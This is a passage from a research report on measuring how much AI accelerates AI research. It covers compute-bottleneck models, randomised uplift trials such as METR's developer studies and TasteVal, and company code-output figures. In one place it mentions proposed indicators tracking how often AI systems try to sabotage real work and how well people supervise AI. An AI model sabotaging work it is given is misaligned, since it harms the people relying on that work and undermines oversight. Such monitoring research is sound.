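They also reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so even if medicine and particle physics stood still, a century of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation. This is true of an ordinary average, but the double bottleneck suggests a different kind of average. Suppose technology in half of the economy advances 20 times as fast as usual, at 25% a year, while the other half stands still. The ordinary average is 12.5% a year, the pace of a century in a decade. After ten years the fast half is 9.3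 times as productive. If the two halves combine with θ at −1, and people and money move freely to the slow half, the whole economy becomes only 2.3 times as productive. That would take about 66 years at the usual rate, so progress is more than six times as fast as normal but falls short of a century in a decade.

The slow half holds back total productivity more as time passes. However far the fast half advances, total productivity can rise at most fourfold, which is equivalent to about 112 years of ordinary progress. The averaging argument is therefore much stronger for the first decade than for later decades.

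### Computing power in AI research

AI research does not have to wait for cells to grow, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists other possible bottlenecks: human judgement, data, and computing power for training models, running AI researchers and testing ideas. By its rough calculation, progress would accelerate by itself only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest the gain has been about 9% per point since AI coding agents appeared, though it has been rising.

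Computing power for experiments may be the most serious of these limits, and Tadepalli's model leaves it out. With a fixed number of chips, adding AI researchers can keep progress accelerating only if more or better thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether it can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their σ measures how easily researchers and computing power can substitute for each other. If σ is above 1, an explosion driven by software alone is possible. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of chips eventually stops the acceleration, unless each advance makes the next so much easier that human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. They consider that exception fairly implausible.

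The data are 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with computing should respond by using much more computing per employee, and these companies did. For each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing, computing per employee rose by about 2.6%. The estimate of σ is therefore 2.58, which makes the two inputs look like good substitutes.

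Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with a measure based on experiments close in size to the largest models, because researchers may need to test ideas at that scale, as a critic of the slow-corporations thought experiment also argued. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than pay, even though computing became cheaper. The new estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

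For the same companies, there therefore appears to be almost unlimited room for an explosion if one counts chips, and none if one counts large experiments. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which measure is right. Their data on chips are better, but if counting chips were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result.

The data are also too weak to settle the matter. The companies do not publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so the second estimate depends only on how the number of employees changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could badly distort the result. The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 if the data start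 in 2020, and to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1, if the price of computing is calculated in another way.

Smaller experiments could get around the bottleneck even if the second measure is right. If researchers can predict how an idea will work in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run 1,000 small experiments with the computing power needed for one large one. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability to predict as constant. If AI researchers kept getting better at it, they could run more and more experiments on the same chips.

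## What a large speed-up would look like in the data

Growth models and bottleneck models produce estimates that differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody knows their main parameters well. Data on actual progress can help to choose between them if researchers first work out what a 2-fold, 10-fold or 100-fold speed-up would look like.

### Two, ten and a hundred times as fast

Suppose researchers without AI would make training algorithms three times as efficient each year, so that a model of a given ability needs a third as much computing as a year earlier. A speed-up of 2 would fit two years of this progress into one, raising efficiency ninefold (3 × 3). A sixfold gain, twice the usual figure, would be a speed-up of only 1.6. A speed-up of 10 would raise efficiency 3¹⁰-fold, or about 59,000-fold. A speed-up of 100 would raise it 3¹⁰⁰-fold, a 48-digit number far larger than the number of calculations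 in any training run, so progress could not stay at that pace for a whole year. Efficiency would triple every 3.7 days until it reached some limit.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other measures, using the rise in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities since September 2024, MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure for ordinary technological growth, and Hassabis's figure of ten years to design a drug.

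| Measure | Usual pace | Speed-up of 2 | Speed-up of 10 | Speed-up of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | 3-fold a year | 9-fold a year | 59,000-fold a year | 3-fold every 3.7 days |
| Index of AI capabilities | 14 points a year | 28 points | 140 points | 1,400 points |
| Time to design a drug | 10 years | 5 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| Technology in the whole economy | 1.25% a year | 2.5% a year | 13% a year | 3.5-fold a year |

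The last row would change this much only if research sped up in nearly every field. A speed-up confined to AI or mathematics would hardly affect it at first.

A speed-up of 2 is hard to detect because the usual pace is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If efficiency rose ninefold in a year, that would be a speed-up of 2.4 against a usual pace of 2.5-fold, 1.8 against 3.5-fold, and a slight slowdown against tenfold. The highest estimate dates from 2026, so it may already include some help from AI. A 59,000-fold rise in a year would be a speed-up of at least 4.8 against any of these estimates.

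Small speed-ups also take longer to stand out from measurement error. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its index, with an uncertainty range about seven points wide. A twofold speed-up would take six months to lift scores seven points above the old trend, and a tenfold speed-up would take less than three weeks. Companies don't release new models that often, so outsiders might see a tenfold speed-up as one very large jump.

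Even a twofold speed-up matters in practice. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, within one year, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

### Which indicators come closest to progress

Time saved on a task is the indicator furthest from progress. It is easy to ask about, but people can mean very different things by it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety organisation, separates four meanings:

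- how much faster the staff would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it
- how many times larger the staff would have to be
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI
- what fraction of the work AI does

A researcher who used to draw one chart might draw ten with AI's help, because each one now takes almost no effort. Drawing all ten by hand would take ten times as long as drawing one, but the gain in useful work is much less than tenfold, since the researcher would not have bothered with the other nine.

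Even under the most demanding definition, staff who work faster do not speed up the field by the same factor. Redwood Research assumes that, if computing power for experiments is held fixed, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to staff speed raised to the power of 0.55. It also assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. If staff work four times as fast, algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast, and AI as a whole about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 plausible, which would make overall progress about 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

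By this formula, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's estimate is closer to 40 times. To make progress 10 times as fast, staff would have to work about 130 times as fast, which is well outside the range in which Redwood trusts the formula. One can therefore infer little about progress from a claim about time saved without a model of everything else that research needs.

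Self-reports add errors of their own. METR (2026) observes that surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains than field experiments, though it is hard to tell by how much surveys overstate the gains. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that people can also understate the gains, because they get used to AI and expect more of it, or stop counting an automated task as part of their job.

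The volume of output, such as lines of code, papers or experiments, is a somewhat better measure of progress than people's sense of how fast they worked, because it counts what they produced. But ten small experiments may teach researchers less than one large one. OpenAI says its counts of code and experiments are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and expects overall progress to lag behind them.

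Results that experts value are better evidence. These might be new methods that an AI company builds into its next model, or proofs that other mathematicians use. Judging such results takes time, and experts may change their minds about which ones are important.

Of all the indicators, improved outcomes in the world are closest to the purpose of research. Benjamin Jones's model could apply to any outcome, from finding the structure of one protein to raising life expectancy. Narrow outcomes respond quickly but may matter little on their own. Life expectancy matters a great deal, but it also depends on diet, wealth and hospitals, and it would respond to a new drug only years later. A good test of a speed-up therefore needs several indicators, some close to the research itself and others close to its final goal.

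Scores on public benchmarks can show that AI research is moving faster but not why, because they measure only its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar point, and concludes that measuring how much AI speeds up its own development requires evidence from inside AI companies.

### What can imitate a speed-up or hide one

In the data, a larger budget can look the same as better research. Doubling the budget doubles progress in Benjamin Jones's model, so progress per dollar is a fairer comparison than total progress. AI companies' staff and computing power have both grown two- to threefold a year or more. The world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, and under Redwood's formula, the same increase in computing power for experiments would by itself make algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast.

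The same idea can also look better in a larger training run. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A company that trained larger models without changing its algorithm would therefore appear to have found a better one.

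A backlog of easy problems has a similar effect. If people usually solve 50 problems a year and a new tool can solve 500 that they have left open, the field may look ten times as productive for a year and then fall back. Looser standards can also raise the count, for example if reviewers accept weaker papers or a benchmark's owners allow more attempts at each question.

Slow adoption of AI and delays in publication can also hide a speed-up. If research sped up tenfold and results took a year to publish, a field would make ten years of progress at the old rate before outsiders saw the first results. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that AI companies use their newest systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before anyone outside noticed. Training runs can take three months or more, which delays the evidence further.

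If problems get harder as AI speeds up research, the speed-up may not show in the data at all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. If staff and computing power then stopped growing but efficiency kept tripling, the graph of efficiency would look unchanged. But in the standard growth equation with λ and β both at 1, progress without AI would have slowed to about half its former rate by the end of the year, so AI would by then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 2. Last year's pace is therefore only a rough substitute for what people would have achieved this year without AI.

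### Bursts and lasting changes of pace

One year of data is not enough to tell a one-time burst from a lasting speed-up. If efficiency normally triples each year and AI finds one extra threefold improvement, efficiency rises ninefold that year, the same as if research were going twice as fast. The next year's gain would fall back to threefold after a burst, but would stay ninefold if research were still going twice as fast.

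Shortening a long process produces a temporary spike in output. Imagine that companies finish 50 drugs a year and each takes ten years, so 500 are under way at any time. If every step suddenly became ten times as fast, all 500 would be finished within a year. Yearly approvals would then return to 50 unless the companies also started developing more drugs, although each new drug would still reach patients nine years sooner.

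*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes two ways AI research could go through such "growth spurts". First, AI may improve only part of the process. If training consists of two steps that cost the same, and AI cuts the cost of one by 90% every year, overall efficiency rises by 82% in the first year, 9% in the second and 1% in the third. Second, there may be little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

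A lasting change can also have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI also reports that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without this ability. People could have produced the whole speed-up by finding a better method, so faster progress alone does not show that AI caused it.

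### Indicators that companies could report

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures for tracking the automation of AI research. Four, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage real work, concern only how well people supervise AI. The other ten bear on how much of the research AI does.

| Measure | Sign of more automation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Higher scores | Test material in the training data |
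| AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | AI alone does best | Choice of tasks and people |
| Computing needed for a given performance | Faster decline | Larger training runs or better data |
| Staff reports of productivity | Larger gains | Novelty |
| AI's part in major decisions | Greater involvement | Subjective judgements of its importance |
| Researchers' use of time | Less coding, more directing and checking of AI | New company priorities |
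| Number of researchers and differences in their performance | Fewer people, wider differences | Funding and the job market |
| Computing used by AI agents inside the company | Larger share | Weaker demand from customers |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Larger share | Larger training runs or dearer chips |
| Actions AI may take without approval | Longer list | Written rules that differ from practice |

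Of these measures, only the computing needed for a given performance tracks progress directly, but it doesn't show whether the best achievable performance is improving. The computing needed to score 50% on a test could fall every year while the best score anyone can reach stays at 75%. The number of researchers is also ambiguous, because while a few essential tasks still need people, companies may hire more of them as AI improves and each person's work becomes more valuable.

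The measures of automation can be most misleading when humans still do only one task, because automating that task could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the measures. Most of them also show changes only after they have happened.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* requests data for estimating the parameters of the growth models. Companies would report how much computing they used to train each model since 2024, how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research, and what share of technical advances came from AI. There are no public figures for spending on running AI for research.

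That gap can change the conclusion about whether progress will accelerate. The return on research is the logarithm of the growth factor for efficiency divided by the logarithm of the growth factor for research effort, and progress accelerates if the return is above 1. If a company spends 30% of its budget on staff, 50% on experiments and 20% on running AI, and these inputs grow two-, three- and tenfold a year, total effort grows 2^0.3 × 3^0.5 × 10^0.2, or about 3.4-fold. If efficiency triples, the return is 0.90, so progress would slow down. Leaving out the AI would give effort growth of only 2.6-fold and a return of 1.16, which would mean acceleration.

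### Experiments that could separate the causes

Company records can show correlations, but they seldom show causes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies could randomly assign staff and computing power to research teams and compare their progress. This would directly test whether extra researchers help when computing power stays fixed, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle from past data.

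The data would have to compare teams of very different sizes to show how staff and computing power combine. Suppose the two matter equally. If they combine by a geometric mean, which allows unlimited gains from either one, doubling the staff alone raises progress by 41%. If they combine by a harmonic mean, in which a shortage of either one strongly limits progress, the rise is 33%. Few experiments on research teams could distinguish these results. With a hundred times the staff, however, progress would rise tenfold under the geometric mean and about twofold under the harmonic mean.

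No company could hire that many people for an experiment. A cheaper version would vary the number of AI agents instead. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, though their answers would have the same weaknesses as other self-reports. Another proposed trial would measure how much productivity rises when researchers get a more capable model, which would come close to measuring the feedback that matters for an intelligence explosion.

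Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time. For example, the agents could try to make NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, more efficient. If λ is 0.75, each tenfold increase in agents should make progress 5.6 times as fast. If there is a ceiling on how many agents can work together, groups above a certain size would achieve no more than smaller ones. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the ceiling rises, which is the number missing from Trammell's model.

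Fixing the period prevents the comparison from being affected by research getting harder over the years, but a large group may still use up the easy improvements before time runs out. Measuring how long each group takes to reach the same target would reduce this problem. How far the result applied to the largest models would still be uncertain, because agents can test many ideas one after another on a small program in the time that a single large training run takes.

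## Controlled trials and tests against human experts

Researchers have already run smaller experiments of this kind. In some, they randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks. In others, they give people and AI systems the same problems. The randomized trials measure *uplift*, how much more a person or team achieves with AI than without it. Researchers randomize because people otherwise use AI where they expect it to help, so comparing tasks done with and without AI would mix up the effect of AI with the choice of task.

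### METR's trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial for which METR recruited 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. They had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

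METR had the developers list their tasks before the coin flip, so it could compare hours spent on tasks whose definitions AI could not have affected. Other field experiments have counted lines of code or completed tasks. AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, because it may write wordier code or lead people to split one job into several. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed about 26% more tasks with an AI assistant.

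In a trial by Becker and colleagues, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed they had saved 20%. The researchers examined 20 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. Many of these were specific to the setting, so the result does not imply that AI slows programmers down in general. The trial also gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, assumes that results would vary between repeated trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, another trial with the same AI could have found anything from a 55% reduction in task time to a near tripling.

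The models in that trial are now far out of date, but the developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant. Skilled people who had just done the work couldn't tell whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys, including METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

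*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. A person who needs 20% less time works 1.25 times as fast (1/0.8), and the table converts the other figures in the same way.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Uplift |
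|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast for the first trial | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| First trial, measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 |

Both confidence intervals for the second trial include zero, so the data are compatible with no time saving. METR also considers the data unreliable, because by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

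### What refusal does to a trial

Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

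Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI and two hours each with it. All ten would take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, an uplift of about 1.8. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from a trial, only the eight that AI does not affect remain, and the trial shows no uplift.

METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Tasks also became harder to time, because developers did other things while an agent worked and could not easily say how long a task had taken them. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound and believes that AI was saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, though it cannot say how much.

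In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate the bias from missing tasks and developers using the published data. Developers saved 6% of their time overall and 12% on tasks where they had expected to save at least an hour. The developer who gained most saved 25%. If half of all tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, the true saving would be about 20%. But the data may not include any tasks like the one that shrinks from 20 hours to two, in which case reweighting the remaining tasks cannot correct for their absence.

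One solution is to let everybody use AI and vary which model they get. METR piloted this design in November 2026 and reported it in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes, or further trains, an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

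Nobody has to give up AI in such a trial, and nobody can hold back a task, because everyone gets the same one. However, the result only compares two models. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be unaided, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 was no help, the figure would be 1.8. A series of such trials could track the gain from each new model, but not how much the first model helped compared with no AI.

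### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Programming is only part of AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measures how well AI does another part, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. It consists of eight open-ended AI research tasks. The tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published the instructions for a similar one, in which the AI must select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages.

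The work on each task goes in rounds. A Researcher, who is either a person or the model under test, describes an experiment in words. A Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the result. The Researcher reads the report and decides what to try next. Every Researcher has the same Coder, so differences in their programming skill don't affect the results. The run ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first.

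Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the human standard for that task.

To compare a model with a human expert, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores and find when the higher scorer first reached it. If the model needs 20 hours of computing to reach the score the expert ended on after 40, it is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results vary greatly between tasks. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and a run with an expert $9,123, most of it the expert's pay.

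The 2.3 figure reflects a gain in quality of thought, because it measures how much a Researcher learns from each hour of computing and excludes time spent thinking while the chip is idle. In the bottleneck models, such a gain is valuable because it works like a larger supply of chips. However, the test allows only one experiment at a time, so the figure means reaching a result in less than half the time on the same chip. It doesn't show that the model would use a thousand chips in parallel 2.3 times as well as a person.

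Efficiency has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final result, measured against the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. At these rates, models would become 16 times as efficient in a year, but their final scores would rise by only 77%.

The two trends are compatible if each improvement takes more computing than the last. Suppose every doubling of computing adds a tenth of the expert's score. A model that becomes 16 times as efficient then gains the equivalent of four doublings, or 40% of the expert's score. It reaches the expert's level quickly and then improves slowly, as any researcher does. Which trend matters more depends on whether a field needs to get the results experts can already produce sooner, or needs results that experts can't produce.

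### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

TasteVal also bears on a question that Whitfill and Wu could not settle, whether extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of chips. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began to predict numerical results beforehand and to list conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, equivalent to saving 28% of the computing, but the runs cost 53% more money. The interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Even if the estimate of 1.38 is right, the extra thinking raised efficiency no more than six weeks of ordinary progress in models would have.

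The trend has a larger effect in the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In that model, AI research needed to become about 15% more productive with each point on Epoch AI's index, and engineers' reports suggested 9%. Jaffe and Sherburn find that efficiency with experiments doubles every 4.6 points, which adds about 15% a point to the effective computing power for experiments. At that rate, if AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers, progress would sustain its own acceleration under most of the values that the model's developers consider plausible. If a third of the budget still went to people, progress would sustain its own acceleration only under the more favourable half of those values, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations.

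They are naive partly because the tasks suit AI. Scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes and gives a clear number, whereas researchers at AI companies often have to work out for themselves what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts never tried the harder version, so they might have done worse too. Models were also worse at accounting for chance. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

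Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the research literature in 540 solutions by models, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' solutions contained none either. Of these, 72% combined known methods, 20% adjusted a known recipe and 8% changed part of one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something new.

AI does less well on problems that people have already worked on extensively. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on the speedrun record from March 2026. People needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each further 1% improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved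 about 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models made no real progress. Agents were better value than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. Opus 4.8 was well below the level of the best experts on the speedrun, but it was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts on TasteVal's fresh tasks, where easy improvements remained.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

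The most lopsided result against human experts comes from physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. Contributors typically took a problem from a recent paper and changed it enough to require a new calculation. For example, one paper dealt with a black hole in five spacetime dimensions, and the new problem was the four-dimensional equivalent. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to adapt it.

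OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and the ability to run its own programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems. The whole set cost $116, or $2.33 a problem. Chandra and colleagues had first marked several of the 49 correct answers wrong, but the contributors rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors in them. Without the web, the model solved 46.

According to Chandra and colleagues, a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need considerably longer. They cut off most runs at eight hours but do not give an average run time, so it has to be estimated. GPT-6 Astra wrote about 18,400 tokens per problem, which takes between six and seven minutes at the speed that Artificial Analysis measured. That would make it a little over 70 times as fast as an expert who takes eight hours, leaving out the time for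 web searches and running programs. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test built on longer research tasks, the same model took 1.2 to 1.7 hours on average, which would make it about five to six times as fast as an expert who takes a day. The true speedup for these calculations is probably between 5 and 70 times.

The cost saving is larger and more certain. Jaffe and Sherburn value their experts' time at $119 an hour, so an eight-hour day costs $952, about 400 times what the model cost.

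Whether the factor is 5 or 70 makes little difference to a whole project, by Amdahl's law. If a physicist spends 20 days of a 100-day project on calculations like these, a factor of 5 speeds up the project 1.19-fold and a factor of 70 speeds it up 1.25-fold. The other 80 days go into constructing a theory, finding a question worth asking about it and turning that question into a calculation. TheoPhysEval's contributors had done all of this before the model saw the problem, and they chose problems with definite answers that they already knew how to find.

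Chandra and colleagues have seen agents struggle with these steps. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is still interesting, but agents rarely do. Agents asked to propose problems tend to dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that these are impressions from using the models, and they have no measurements to support them.

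The 100-day example also assumes that physicists would work the same way as before. If a calculation costs $2.33 instead of taking a day, they can check every step of an argument or work out a hundred variations instead of choosing one. Some of that extra work would lead to discoveries that the example doesn't count.

### Randomised studies in other sciences

The largest randomised study outside software tested a language model's advice to researchers on their papers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covered 31,020 preprints in 150 fields, all posted in the first half of 2024. For a random half of the preprints, the researchers received an email linking to the model's comments. Over the following month, they posted 12.55% more revised versions than researchers in the other half.

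In absolute terms, the rise was 0.005 revisions per paper, or about 78 additional revisions across more than 15,000 papers. Few authors revise a paper in any given month, and some never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments must have been larger. The effect appeared mainly among early-career researchers, those with fewer widely cited papers and those outside English-speaking countries, and was indistinguishable from zero for established researchers. The control group got no email, so part of the difference may come from simply being reminded of the paper. The additional revisions also may not have improved the papers.

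In a smaller experiment, 69 students, researchers and professional developers did programming work both with and without AI. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* reports that they typically completed more than twice as much of the task with AI.

Studies without random assignment give much higher figures. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a group of climate scientists wrote a report with an AI system and then estimated how long a comparable one would have taken without it. All of them thought AI had made them at least twice as fast, and 31% thought it had made them more than ten times as fast. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was 0.84 times normal, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If the climate scientists overestimated by as much, a reported factor of 2 would actually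 be 1.3, but a reported factor of 10 would still be nearly 7. Nobody knows whether the error is the same for writing reports as for repairing software.

### From one task to a whole field

A good trial can show that AI caused a gain on a particular kind of task, for particular people, over a few hours or days. Adding up these gains does not show how fast a field will progress, even if the trials cover every task, because researchers depend on each other.

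If 20 researchers share a cluster of chips that can run 20 experiments a week, each can run one. If AI halves the time a person needs to prepare an experiment, and a trial gives it to one researcher, that researcher submits two a week and the group submits 21. The cluster divides its time evenly among the 21 experiments, so the researcher with AI completes about 1.9 a week and each of the others about 0.95. The trial correctly records a twofold uplift. But if all 20 researchers get AI, they submit 40 experiments a week and the cluster still runs only 20, so the group completes no more than before.

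Trials can also miss benefits. When a researcher with AI finds a better method, colleagues in the control group can use it too, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

Evidence on larger units of work is mixed. Developers who use AI write much more code but do not release as much new software, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Yet models can fall short of that standard and still make the people who use them much faster. To estimate the pace of progress at Anthropic, METR compared successive models' scores over time instead of running a trial, and concluded that they had improved 1.9 times as fast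 since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

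## Output records and surveys from AI developers

Company records can cover whole research teams for years, while most trials last hours or days. But the records have no control group, and the companies choose what to publish. AI developers have released figures on how much code their staff write, how productive the staff feel and how fast their models improve. These figures differ greatly, partly because they measure different things.

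### What eight times as much code is worth

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day into the company's shared programs as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few percent before February 2025.

Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Nobody outside the company audited the figures, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

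In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the eightfold rise might mean for research. (The conclusions are Kwa's own, and some colleagues disagree with them.) The simplest version treats a researcher's output as a geometric mean of code and everything else, such as planning, reading and writing. If AI helps only with code, the researcher's uplift is

U = M^β,

where M is the factor by which code output has risen and β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

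Kwa varied σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work, and found that the choice of average makes very little difference here, although it made an enormous difference in Benjamin Jones's model of research.

| σ | Coding speed per hour, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
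| 1 (geometric mean) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If extra code adds little without more of the other work, as when σ is 0.5, sensible researchers shift time away from coding. To produce eight times as much code in 17% of their hours, they must write it 23 times as fast. They spend the time they save on the other work, which increases by two-thirds. If code can replace most other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain in coding speed would explain the eightfold increase.

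This agreement is partly luck, because the choice of σ matters least when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to the 8-fold rise used here. β, the share of researchers' time spent coding before AI, matters far more. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if β is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, and would like to see a fuller analysis that varies it.

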